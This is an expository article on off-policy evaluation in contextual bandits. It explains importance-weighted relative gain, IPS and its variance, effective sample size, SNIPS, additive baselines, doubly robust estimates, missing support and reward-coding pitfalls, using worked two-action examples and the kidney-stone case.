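# Importance-weighted relative gain as a test of whether a learned policy improves on the logging policy

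## Logged decisions, importance weights and the relative gain

Importance-weighted relative gain is an estimate, made from past records alone, of how much better or worse a new decision rule would do than the rule that produced those records. It belongs to off-policy evaluation, a branch of statistics and machine learning. Web companies use such estimates to choose advertisements, news articles or notifications, and the same calculation applies to medical treatments. The usual alternative is a live experiment that splits users at random between the old system and the new one. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of the advertising system behind the Bing search engine, notes that such an experiment needs a complete implementation of the change, typically takes a couple of months, and competes with other experiments for limited traffic.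 An estimate from the log avoids these drawbacks, so it is often made before a live experiment.

### What the log holds

The setting is a contextual bandit, in which a system observes a context x (such as a user's history), picks an action a from a finite set, and receives a reward r, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for none. A policy gives each action a probability in each context. The logging policy μ, also called the behaviour policy, made the decisions in the log. The learned policy π is trained on that log. The value of a policy, V(π), is the average reward it would earn if it made all the decisions.

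Each record has four entries: the context, the action, the reward, and the propensity, which is the probability μ(a | x) with which the logging policy chose that action in that context. No record contains the reward for an action the system did not take. Strehl, Langford and colleagues, in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, stress that this distinguishes the problem from ordinary supervised learning. Old labelled images are enough to test a new image classifier, because the label determines whether any answer is right, but when a new policy is run on old contexts, the log has no reward for most of the actions it chooses.

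Averaging rewards over only the records in which the logged action matches the learned policy's choice is misleading whenever the logging policy gave an action mainly to the easy cases. Bottou and colleagues show this with a medical example. Of 700 kidney-stone patients, half had open surgery and half had a less invasive procedure through a puncture in the skin. The puncture succeeded more often overall, but surgery succeeded more often for both small and large stones. The puncture had the higher overall success rate because doctors had used it for most of the small stones, which were the milder cases.

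| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | Average of matching records | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) | 78% | 83% |
| Puncture | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) | 83% | 78% |

Judged by the average of matching records, always operating looks five points worse than always using the puncture. Applying importance weights to the same counts reverses the order, as the last column shows. Matching is safe when the logging policy drew every action uniformly at random, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) restricts it to such logs. Importance weighting does not need this restriction.

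### The reweighting identity

To correct for this, we weight each record so that it also represents similar patients who received the other treatment. Surgery was given to 87 of the 357 patients with small stones, so each of those 87 counts about 4.1 times, and to 263 of the 343 with large stones, so each of those counts about 1.3 times. Adding up the weighted successes and dividing by all 700 patients gives the 83% in the table.

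In general the importance weight of a record is w = π(a | x) / μ(a | x), the learned policy's probability of the logged action divided by the propensity. For a fixed context, the expected weighted reward under the logging policy is

E[w·r | x] = Σₐ μ(a | x) · [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] · E[r | x, a]

= Σₐ π(a | x) · E[r | x, a].

The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the expected reward of the learned policy in that context. Averaging over contexts gives E[w·r] = V(π). The plain average of weight times reward over the n records, (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the learned policy's value, meaning that its errors average to zero over many logs. This estimate is called inverse propensity scoring, or IPS. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, point out that it requires no assumptions about how rewards depend on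 contexts and actions, which is a large part of its appeal.

The cancellation also needs μ(a | x) to be above zero wherever π(a | x) is, a condition called support. The lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) call it "coverage in logging". An action that the logging policy never takes adds nothing to the sum, however high its reward would have been. Support is a weak condition because any positive probability satisfies it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger assumption for its two-action setting, where each action must have at least some known minimum probability in every context. Support can hold even when overlap, meaning how often the logging policy takes the actions that the learned policy prefers, is very low.

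The propensities must also be correct. A system that chooses actions at random can log the probability of each action as it chooses. Many older logs lack these probabilities, and some come from policies that never randomised. Strehl and colleagues estimate the missing probabilities by regression, and argue that this can work even with deterministic policies. If the system always showed advertisement a on Monday and always b on Tuesday, with equal traffic from the same population of users, then over the two days it behaved like a policy that chose between them by tossing a fair coin.

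Reweighting can also mislead when a hidden cause, one missing from the recorded context, influenced both the action and the reward. The absence of such a cause is usually called unconfoundedness. If the surgeons had also considered the patients' general health, the reweighted figures in the table could be as misleading as the raw ones, because they correct only for stone size. Bottou and colleagues regard active randomisation as the solution, since a random draw by the system has no common cause with the outcome.

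The last assumption concerns time, because the identity applies to the period of the log. Bottou and colleagues distinguish how the system would have performed during that period from how it will perform once someone changes it. Agarwal and Kakade allow the first to be used as a prediction of the second only where the distribution of contexts and rewards stays the same. That distribution may change in advertising, since advertisers adjust their bids to a new system and users learn to ignore bad advertisements.

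### From policy value to relative gain

A policy value on its own rarely settles anything. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, a paper on recommender systems, observe that the decision to ship a new policy turns on its difference from the one in production. When the logging policy is itself the baseline, that side of the comparison needs no weights. Its own actions fill the log, so the average logged reward, r̄, estimates its value directly. The relative gain is

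[(1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ − r̄] / r̄.

The numerator equals (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1)rᵢ, so a rewarded record counts in favour of the learned policy if that policy would have taken the logged action more often than the logging policy did, and against it if less often. Dividing by a positive r̄ does not change the sign, so a test of whether the gain exceeds zero can use the numerator alone. This helps because the numerator is exactly unbiased and the ratio only approximately so. A percentage gain also requires a reward with a natural zero, such as clicks or revenue, because adding a constant to every reward would change the percentage.

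The literature has no single name for this quantity. Jeunen and Ustimenko use the word "improvement". Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, calls (w − 1)r the importance-weighted advantage. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) uses "uplift" for the offline estimate for the test policy minus the production average, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) describes a website estimating its "gain in revenue" from a new ad-selection policy. "Uplift" is an awkward choice because uplift modelling is a neighbouring field that estimates how a treatment's effect differs from person to person. "Relative gain" describes the formula and is not a standard term in the field.

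Jeunen and Ustimenko note that the logging policy is often the production system with extra randomness, added to make the log informative about other actions. In that case, relative gain measures improvement over the randomised version. To compare the learned policy with the production policy itself, they weight the same records a second time, with the production policy's probabilities in the numerator, and subtract this estimate from the learned policy's.

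### A two-action example

An example system has two actions, A and B, and no context. The logging policy plays A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. The reward is 1 with probability 0.12 for A and 0.15 for B, and 0 otherwise. The learned policy always plays B.

The logging policy's value is 0.99 × 0.12 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.1203, and the learned policy's is 0.15, so the true relative gain is about 25%. Every A record has weight 0, because the learned policy would never play A, and every B record has weight 1/0.01 = 100. The expected weighted reward is therefore 0.01 × 100 × 0.15 = 0.15, which matches the learned policy's value, as the identity requires. In the difference form, A records have a factor of −1 and B records a factor of 99, so the expected value is −0.1188 + 0.1485 = 0.0297, the difference between the two policies' values.

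Suppose a log of 1,000 records contains ten B records, which is about the number expected, and two of those ten earned a reward. The estimated value of the learned policy is then 2 × 100 / 1,000 = 0.20. If the average logged reward equals its expected value of 0.1203, the relative gain is about +66%.

Support holds here, the propensities are exact, a random draw picked every action, and the environment did not change. The estimate is still more than two and a half times the true gain because it depends on two records. One more or one fewer rewarded B record would have changed the estimated value by 0.10.

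### The gain as a check before deployment

A team can use this figure to approve the learned policy, reject it, or send it to a live test. In web companies, a good result seems normally to lead to a live test. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), who work at the online marketplace Thumbtack, call off-policy estimation the standard pre-deployment screen for bandit policies in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, and in their own protocol passing only clears a candidate for a live test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for notifications on a platform named Horizon. Estimators run automatically on the logged data, the estimates are used to choose which policies are worth testing online, and a policy that passes goes to a fraction of the traffic. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves,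 Laurentino and colleagues (2026) rank candidate policies on data from finished experiments. They treat the result as a forecast for screening and state that it is not a guarantee.

Other settings need a more demanding check. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, give the example of traders, who must backtest a strategy learned from past data before they use it. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, says that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, "with quantified confidence", that it improves on the status quo.

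How strongly a positive estimate supports a claim depends on the claim. The positive sign is a fact about one log. In the example, the estimate is positive because two rewarded B records, which count for 100 each, outweigh the roughly 120 rewards in the whole log.

The probability that the learned policy is better depends on what else could have produced the same log. Suppose the only other possibility is that B gives a reward with probability 0.11, in which case always playing B would be a mistake, and suppose both possibilities looked equally likely beforehand. A log with two rewards in ten B records and an estimated gain of +66% then raises the probability that the learned policy is better only from 50% to about 56%.

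Calling a policy certified better is a claim about the procedure that approved it. Wang defines a sound certificate as a rule, computed from the log, that approves a non-improving policy with probability at most δ, a small number fixed in advance such as 0.05. This limit must hold in every environment that is compatible with the known logging probabilities and in which the new policy is no better than the old, however unlikely that environment seemed. Wang's definition covers episodes of many steps, of which a single decision is the simplest case. A rule that approves every policy with a positive estimate does not meet this standard. If B's true mean reward were 0.11, that rule would approve the worse policy in roughly three out of ten logs of 1,000 records.

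Soundness limits how often bad policies pass, which is different from the share of passing policies that are bad. If 95 of every 100 candidates are no improvement, a sound rule with δ = 0.05 may approve almost five of them, about as many as the five good ones it could find. A rule that never approves anything is sound, so a useful certificate must also approve good policies on logs of a realistic size. The common method, which Sawarni and colleagues follow, is to compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement, a figure that lies below the true one with high probability, and to adopt the new policy only if that bound is above zero. For the log with two rewarded B records, the bound is well below zero, so the logging policy stays in place.

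## How noise in the estimate grows as the learned policy leaves the log

In the two-action example, the estimated gain was 66% and the true gain was 25%. An error of this size is normal for such a log. The typical error depends mostly on how much the learned policy differs from the logging policy, so an analyst can work out much of it before looking at any rewards.

### The variance of the IPS estimate

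The IPS estimate is an average of n independent terms, each a weight times a reward. The variance of such an average is the variance of one term divided by n:

Var(IPS) = (1/n) · (E[w²r²] − V(π)²).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Because the weights are squared, rare actions cause most of the noise. Suppose the logging policy takes an action one time in a hundred and the learned policy always takes it. The action makes up only a hundredth of the log, but its squared weight is 10,000, so it contributes 100 times as much to E[w²r²] as it would if the logging policy always took it too.

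If no reward is larger than R, the variance is at most R²·E[w²]/n, so the mean squared weight sets the scale of the error. In a given context it is

E[w² | x] = Σₐ μ(a | x) · [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)]² = Σₐ π(a | x)² / μ(a | x).

This sum is closely related to the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

χ²(π, μ) = Σₐ (π − μ)² / μ = Σₐ π² / μ − 1.

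The second form comes from expanding the square and using that each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The mean squared weight is therefore 1 plus the chi-square divergence averaged over contexts. Since the mean weight is 1, the variance of the weights equals this average divergence. *RL-PLUS* (2025), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, proves the same identity and adds that the variance can become extremely large even when support holds. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) expresses the moments of the weights through the related Rényi divergence and notes that the variance of the estimate is sometimes infinite. With finitely many contexts and actions, support keeps the variance of the estimate finite, though it can still be large.

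The effective sample size is n divided by the mean squared weight, and it gives a rough count of the records that determine the estimate. An analyst computes it from a log as (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), the result lies between 1, when a single record has all the weight, and n, when all weights are equal.

For a learned policy that always plays B, the mean squared weight is 1 divided by the logging policy's probability of playing B. The table applies this to 1,000 records, with B earning a reward 15% of the time, as in the two-action example.

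| Logging probability of B | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size | Rewarded B records expected | Standard error of the estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 150 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 500 | 75 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 15 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.122 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.387 |

In the example row, where the probability is 0.01, E[w²r²] is 0.01 × 100² × 0.15 = 15, and subtracting 0.15² leaves a variance of about 14.98. Dividing by 1,000 records and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.122. That is roughly 100% of the logged average of 0.1203, while the true gain is 25%. The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of records, so it would take about 17,000 records to bring it down to 0.03, the true difference between the two policies.

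### What effective sample size leaves out

In the example, only B records have a non-zero weight, and their weights are all equal, so the effective sample size is the number of B records, about ten. A live trial that played B every time would have a standard error of 0.122 after eight or nine plays, so the log of 1,000 records is slightly less informative than its effective sample size implies.

The agreement is not always this good. The formula comes from work by Kong in 1992. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) reconstructed its derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* and found so many assumptions and approximations that they hesitate to call the result even a reasonable approximation. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that one step drops the quantity being averaged, which here is the reward. It accepts the formula as a generic measure when there are many different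 quantities of interest, but warns that the omission may cause substantial error. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) repeats the warning for all diagnostics computed from weights alone.

The effective sample size doesn't account for how much the rewards vary. In the example, if B's reward were always exactly 0.15, one B record would be enough to learn its value, but the effective sample size would still be ten. When the rewards are 0 or 1, only one or two of those ten records have a reward of 1.

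A second problem is that the log may not contain the records that make the weights uneven. Suppose the logging policy plays B once in a thousand times and the learned policy plays it once in ten. B records then have weight 100 and A records about 0.9. The true mean squared weight is 10.8, which implies an effective sample size of about 93 in 1,000 records. But 37% of such logs contain no B record. Every weight in them is equal, so the formula returns 1,000, the best possible figure, even though these logs hold no information about B. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* addresses a related problem by estimating how heavy the tail of the weights is. The paper found that, for plain importance sampling, effective sample size was highly unreliable once the tail was heavy enough to make the variance infinite.

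### The spread of estimates over many logs

The estimates in the example spread asymmetrically around the truth, which the standard error of 0.122 does not show. The estimated value is 0.10 times the count of rewarded B records, and that count closely follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events) with mean 1.5.

| Rewarded B records | Share of logs | Estimated value | Relative gain if the logged average is 0.1203 |
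|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0 | −100% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.10 | −17% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.20 | +66% |
| 3 | 13% | 0.30 | +149% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.40 | +233% |
| 5 or more | 2% | 0.50 or more | +316% or more |

The estimated gain is negative in every log with no rewarded B record and in nearly every log with exactly one. About 55% of logs fall into these two groups, even though the learned policy is better. A log of this size can give an estimate near the true +25% only if its logged average is unusual.

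The estimate is still unbiased because its errors cancel on average. It is too low by an average of 0.09 in the 56% of logs where it falls below the true value of 0.15, and too high by about 0.11 in the other 44%. The imbalance is worse when overlap is weaker. If the logging policy played B once in a thousand times, 86% of logs would give an estimate of zero, and the rest would give 1.0 or more. An unbiased estimate of this kind is usually too low, because occasional large overestimates offset many underestimates.

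Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, observed the same pattern in experiments on a related problem, choosing between predictive models when the data come from a biased sample. With small samples, their weighted estimate of a model's error was too large on most datasets and far too small on a few. This led to poor choices of model settings, even though the estimator was unbiased.

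The true standard error is unknown in practice, so an analyst computes one from the log, and the skew affects that figure too. *Advances in Importance Sampling* remarks that approximating the variance of a weighted estimate is usually harder than the original problem. In the example, the lowest IPS estimates appear to be the most precise. The computed standard error is 0.20 for a log with four rewarded B records, 0.10 for a log with one, and zero for a log with none.

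More records reduce both the spread and the skew. With 10,000 records, the expected number of rewarded B records is 15, and the share of logs with a negative estimate falls to about 23%.

### Comparing both policies on the same records

Since the aim is a comparison, some of the noise in the two policy values may cancel. This is the idea behind Δ-OPE, the method of Jeunen and Ustimenko, which treats the difference as the quantity to estimate and computes its variance directly. For a learned policy and a logging policy on the same records, that variance is

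Var(difference) = Var(IPS) + Var(r̄) − 2·Cov(IPS, r̄).

The covariance is positive when logs that overestimate one policy's value tend to overestimate the other's. The difference has a smaller variance than the learned policy's value alone if Var(r̄) < 2·Cov(IPS, r̄). Pairing changes the interval an analyst can put around the estimated difference but not the estimate itself, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the averages.

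The condition holds in the example, but the standard error falls only from 0.122 to 0.1217. Per record, the variance is 14.978 + 0.106 − 0.264 = 14.82. The reduction is small because the two policies have almost nothing in common, which leaves little shared noise to remove.

Pairing helps much more when the policies are similar. Suppose the learned policy only raises B's share from 1% to 2%. Its weights are then 0.99 for A and 2 for B, and the standard error is 0.0104 for its value alone but 0.0012 for the difference. However, the true difference also shrinks, to 0.0003. In every record, w − 1 is exactly 1/99 of what it is for the policy that always plays B, so the two estimated differences always have the same sign. A small shift toward B therefore reduces the loss if B is worse, and the paired standard error shrinks in proportion, but the log provides no more evidence about whether B is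 better than A.

When a learned policy copies the logging policy in most contexts and departs from it in a few, the records from unchanged contexts have weight 1. They contribute nothing to the estimated difference, so the noise in their rewards doesn't affect it. The same cancellation occurs when the baseline is a production policy that differs from the logging policy. The learned and production policies may both be far from the logging policy and have large weights, but the difference weights each reward by (π − π_production)/μ, which is small wherever the two policies agree.

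Jeunen and Ustimenko tested the method in simulated recommendation problems with 5 to 15 possible actions, comparing a policy based on logistic regression with one based on a random forest. Over 1,000 repetitions, pairing detected real differences more often than separate estimates did. In a second simulation with continuous actions, the separate intervals overlapped in every setting, so they never detected a difference. Part of this contrast arises because requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is a stricter test than requiring a single interval for the difference to exclude zero.

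### Baselines, self-normalisation and reward models

Other remedies reduce the noise in the learned policy's own value. To see what they can achieve, it helps to split the variance by its causes. Let r*(x, a) be the average reward of an action in a context, σ² the variance of the reward around that average, and r̂(x, a) a model's prediction of it. Wang and colleagues use the following decomposition for the doubly robust estimate, which includes IPS as the special case where the model always predicts zero:

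n · Var = E[w²σ²] + Varₓ(E[w·r* | x]) + Eₓ[Varₐ(w·(r̂ − r*))].

The first term is the randomness of rewards, multiplied by the squared weights. The second is variation between contexts. The third comes from the logging policy's random choice of action and is the only one a better r̂ can reduce. For IPS in the example, the three terms are 12.75, 0 and 2.23. Removing the third would lower the standard error from 0.122 to 0.113.

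**An additive baseline** is the simplest way to attack the third term. It subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − β).

The weights have an expected value of 1, so a fixed β causes no bias. It helps most when rewards are high and vary little. If the reward in the example were 1 for a user who stays on the site, and 85% of users stayed after B, the standard error of plain IPS would be 0.29. A log that happened to have twelve B records instead of ten would overstate the value by about a fifth. With β = 0.85, the standard error returns to 0.113.

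Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, derived the constant that minimises the variance:

β* = E[(w² − w)·r] / E[w² − w].

This is an average reward in which records with large weights count heavily. Jeunen and Ustimenko derived the corresponding constant for a paired comparison. In the example, pairing with the best baseline gives the difference a standard error of 0.112, which is still 93% of the logged average.

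**Self-normalised IPS**, or SNIPS, divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the example, it is the share of B records that earned a reward. Two rewards among fourteen B records give 0.14, whereas IPS gives 0.20 regardless of how many B records went unrewarded. The standard error is about 0.113, and the share of logs with a negative estimated gain falls from 55% to about 44%. SNIPS always stays within the range of the logged rewards, while IPS can give a click rate above 1. But SNIPS has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

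In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues tried to improve on SNIPS by dividing each weight by a local average over similar contexts. On ten datasets built from classification problems, this mostly helped when the propensities came from an imperfect model. With exact propensities the two methods usually performed alike, and with continuous rewards the new method did worse.

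SNIPS needs no tuning, which has made it a common default. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that the best additive baseline is at least as good in large samples. Their proof compares SNIPS with the baseline estimate that uses β = V(π). Write X̄ for the average of weight times reward and W̄ for the average weight. SNIPS is X̄/W̄, the baseline estimate is V(π) + X̄ − V(π)·W̄, and the gap between them is

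(X̄ − V(π)·W̄) · (1 − W̄) / W̄.

Both X̄ − V(π)·W̄ and 1 − W̄ shrink toward zero as the log grows, so their product shrinks faster than either. It changes the mean squared error only by an amount of order 1/n², while the error itself is of order 1/n. In a large log, then, SNIPS behaves like a baseline estimate with β fixed at V(π). Since β* is the best possible constant, SNIPS can at most tie with it. The difference in variance simplifies to

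Var(w) · (V(π) − β*)² / n.

In the example, β* equals V(π) because all B records have the same weight, so SNIPS has the same variance as the optimal baseline. The two constants differ when the average reward on the heavily weighted records is unusually high or low. Suppose users fall into two equally large groups. In the first, the logging policy plays B half the time and B earns a reward 30% of the time. In the second, it plays B 1% of the time and B earns a reward 10% of the time. V(π) is 0.20, but β* is about 0.10, close to the reward rate of the group with the large weights. SNIPS then has almost the same variance as plain IPS, while the optimal baseline reduces the variance by about a tenth.

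The theorem assumes bounded weights and rewards and applies to large logs. In practice, β* must also be estimated from data. Estimating it from the same log adds a bias of order 1/n, the same order as the bias of SNIPS, but splitting the log avoids this. Jeunen and Gupta still call SNIPS stable and convenient for very small samples, and they expect it to differ little from the β* estimator when the policies are close.

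**The doubly robust estimate** replaces the constant with a prediction for each context and action:

(1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ)·r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ·(rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

The example has no contexts, so the natural prediction for B is the share of B records that earned a reward. The correction then averages to zero, and the estimate equals the SNIPS estimate. A reward model helps more when rewards differ predictably between contexts. Yin and colleagues note that a good one can substantially improve on the plain average of logged rewards even when estimating the logging policy's own value, where every weight equals 1.

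The evidence on how much reward models help is mixed. Wang and colleagues expect the doubly robust estimate to beat IPS whenever the model is at least moderately good. Gupta and colleagues stress that lower variance is not guaranteed, and in their simulations the optimal constant baseline had a smaller error than the doubly robust estimate. On real recommendation logs from the online shop ZOZOTOWN, the average relative error was 12.8% for IPS, 11.4% for doubly robust, 11.1% for SNIPS and 10.8% for the optimal baseline. The last three differ by much less than their standard deviations of almost 4 points, so this test does not establish a ranking among them.

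Wang and colleagues also proved that when contexts rarely repeat and nothing is known about how rewards depend on them, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of IPS or the doubly robust estimate by more than a constant factor. That worst-case error grows with the squared weights, as the variance does.

### Agreement between the logger and the learned policy

None of these remedies reduces E[w²σ²], which makes up 85% of the variance of IPS in the example. It can be reduced only with more records or with a log in which the logging policy took the learned policy's actions more often. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) studies what makes a log good in this respect when the task is to decide who receives a treatment, such as a retention offer, under a fixed budget. The learned policy gives each person a score and treats the top fraction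 k.

A deterministic learned policy takes one action per person. If q(x) is the probability that the logging policy takes the same action in context x, the mean squared weight in that context is 1/q(x), and in large logs the effective sample size divided by n approaches 1/E[1/q(x)]. The average E[1/q(x)] is very sensitive to disagreement between the two policies. If q is 0.98 for nine people in ten and 0.02 for the tenth, the effective sample size is about 17% of the log.

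Li varied how sharply the logger chooses, meaning how close its probabilities are to 0 or 1. Over the main range tested, sharpness mattered little as long as the logger used the same score as the learned policy, and the median effective sample size stayed between 52% and 56% of the log. The source of the logger's score mattered much more. The table shows the results for the sharpest setting in the main experiment. A failure is a combination of dataset, policy and budget in which the IPS estimate typically missed the reference value by more than 10%.

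| Logger's score | Median largest weight | Median effective sample size | Failures of IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the learned policy's | 4.0 | 56% of records | 8.3% |
| From another learned model | 16.2 | 42% of records | 13.3% |
| Unrelated to the learned policy | 50.0 | 19% of records | 31.7% |

Two policies that use the same score can still treat different people. Li's logger treated people with above-average scores more often than not, while a learned policy with a 10% budget treats only the top tenth. The logger therefore tends to treat people between those two cutoffs, and the learned policy never does. When Li made the logger extremely sharp, the median effective sample size for that budget fell to 6%, but the same sharpness raised it to 96% when the logger's cutoff matched the learned policy's. Sharp choices therefore help when the two policies agree and do great harm when they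 don't. Matching the cutoffs in the main experiment also removed the failures in the first row of the table, while the unrelated logger still failed in 26.7% of cases.

These failures occurred even though every propensity was at least 0.02, which kept the weights at or below 50. Clipping the largest weights further, a common response to noisy estimates, did not help because the failures came from the spread of many moderately large weights rather than from a few extreme ones.

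Effective sample size was a fairly good guide to which logs were risky. When the propensities were exact, it correctly ranked a combination that failed against one that did not about 85% of the time. But a team normally has one log and several candidate policies. Across 450 logs, the median within-log correlation between effective sample size and error was only −0.11, and the correlation had the expected negative sign in just 58% of logs. With an unrelated logger, effective sample size did no better than chance.

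Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because the error in one log is a single random draw, and even the exact standard error would rank such draws poorly. The benchmark is also limited because Li generated all the logging decisions artificially and studied only two actions with equal costs. The threshold that best separated safe from risky cases, an effective sample size of 36% of the log, did not carry over to other datasets. In one with about 5,000 logged records, no estimate was off by as much as 10%, however low the effective sample size was. A low effective sample size is therefore a reason to look for a log that agrees better with the learned policy, but a poor basis for choosing between candidate policies on an existing log.

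## Errors that more data do not remove

The noise described so far shrinks as the log grows, but other errors stay the same size, so the estimated gain converges to a wrong value even with unlimited data. The standard error does not reflect these errors, because it only measures how much the estimate would vary between logs of the same kind. For several of them, an analyst can still work out whether they raise or lower the estimated gain.

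### Actions the log never contains

Suppose that in 30% of contexts the logging policy never plays B, perhaps because an old business rule forbids it. In the other 70% it plays B 1% of the time, as before, and B earns a reward 15% of the time everywhere. A policy that always plays B is still about 25% better than the logging policy. But the log can contain B records from only 70% of contexts, so even with unlimited data the policy's estimated value is 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. The logged average is about 0.120, so the estimated gain is −13%.

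Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the general formula. With r*(x, a) again standing for the average reward of an action in a context, the lasting error of IPS is

−E[Σ π(a | x) · r*(x, a)], summed over the actions that the logging policy never takes in context x.

In the example this is −0.3 × 0.15 = −0.045. IPS in effect gives every action missing from the log a reward of zero, so the gain comes out too low if rewards are zero or positive and too high if they are zero or negative, as when the log records costs. Sachdeva and colleagues illustrate the second case with rewards between −1 and 0. A policy with a true value of −0.7 can look as good as one with a true value of −0.1 if 60% of its decisions are actions missing from the log, and more data does not correct this error.

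Missing support is common in some systems. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes advertising auctions in which the highest bidder wins with certainty, so every losing advertisement has a propensity of zero. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) adds the case of actions that did not exist when the system collected the log. Rankings make the problem worse. A toy example in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) has three items, which have six possible orders, and a logger that always produces the same order, which leaves the other five without support.

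SNIPS replaces the assumption of zero reward in the forbidden contexts with the assumption that B earns the same average reward there as elsewhere. It divides 0.105 by the mean weight, here 0.7, and returns 0.15, which is correct only because B does earn the same reward everywhere in this example. If B earned a reward just 5% of the time in the forbidden contexts, which might be why the rule exists, the true value would be 0.12 and the true gain about zero, but SNIPS would still give a gain of 25%.

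A reward model can fill the gap with predictions, and the remaining error depends on how accurate they are for actions nobody has tried. Sachdeva and colleagues compare this with two other remedies. One forbids the learned policy from taking any action the logging policy never took, even if that action is the best one. The other limits the total probability the learned policy may give to such actions, and they found it particularly effective. Without a remedy or a further assumption, the log in the example only places the learned policy's value between 0.105 and 0.405, which is not enough to establish an improvement.

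### How the reward is coded

Even where support holds, the IPS estimate can depend on where zero is set on the reward scale. If an analyst adds a constant C to every reward, the true value of every policy and the logged average both rise by C, but the IPS estimate rises by C times the mean weight. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, describe this as a defect of the estimator. The estimated difference between the two policies changes by C × (mean weight − 1), although the policies have not changed.

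One possible log of 1,000 records from the original two-action example has five B records, one of them rewarded, and an average logged reward of 0.12. Each B record has weight 100, so the mean weight is 500 / 1,000 = 0.5. The table compares the usual reward coding, 1 for a click and 0 for no click, with a coding of 0 for a click and −1 for no click.

| Estimator and coding | Estimated value of learned policy | Logged average | Difference |
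|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, 0/1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| IPS, −1/0 | −0.40 | −0.88 | +0.48 |
| SNIPS, 0/1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | +0.08 |
| SNIPS, −1/0 | −0.80 | −0.88 | +0.08 |

IPS turns a loss into a large gain. The log has five B records where about ten were expected, and IPS counts the missing records as zeros. Zero is the worst result in the first coding and the best in the second. SNIPS gives the same difference in both codings because it averages over only the B records that exist. If the analyst sets the additive baseline of the previous section to the logged average, its difference is the SNIPS difference multiplied by the mean weight, here 0.04, so the two differences always have the same sign.

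About 7% of logs of this size have five B records or fewer, so the example is unlucky but plausible. With support and correct propensities, the mean weight approaches 1 as the log grows and the reward coding stops mattering, but if support is missing, the coding matters however large the log gets. In the variant where a rule forbids B in 30% of contexts, the mean weight settles at 0.7, and the change of coding moves the difference from −0.015 to +0.285. Recomputing the gain with a shifted reward tests for this problem and takes little compute. If the sign changes, it was determined by where zero was set on the reward scale and not by what users did.

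### The mean weight as a check

For any learned policy, the mean weight has an expected value of 1 if support holds and the propensities are right. To see what a different value means, let c(x, a) be the factor by which the reweighted log overcounts or undercounts an action in a context. It is 1 if everything is in order, 0 if the logging policy never takes the action, and the true propensity divided by the recorded one if the record is wrong. In an endless log,

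mean weight = E[Σₐ π(a | x) · c(x, a)],

IPS estimate = E[Σₐ π(a | x) · c(x, a) · r*(x, a)].

The mean weight therefore measures the average miscounting, but the error of the estimate depends on how the miscounting is related to rewards. When missing support is the only fault, 1 minus the mean weight is exactly the share of the learned policy's decisions that cannot be evaluated from the log, which is 30% in the variant above.

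London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, built two tests on this fact. The first computes the mean weight for a policy that picks every action with equal probability. If the logging policy supports only nine of ten actions on average, the expected mean weight is at most 0.9. The second computes the mean weight for policies that always pick one particular action, and is meant for systems in which a later component changes the choice. For example, a recommender may draw an item and record its probability, after which a safety filter rejects the item because the user is a child. The log then holds fewer of these items than their recorded propensities imply. In simulations with ten actions and 100,000 records, the tests seldom missed the absence of the rarest action when it was absent from about a tenth or more of the records.

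The check needs a long log because the mean weight is noisy. In the two-action example, its standard error is 0.31 with 1,000 records and 0.03 with 100,000. A mean weight of 0.7 could easily occur by chance in the shorter log, but in the longer one it clearly indicates a fault.

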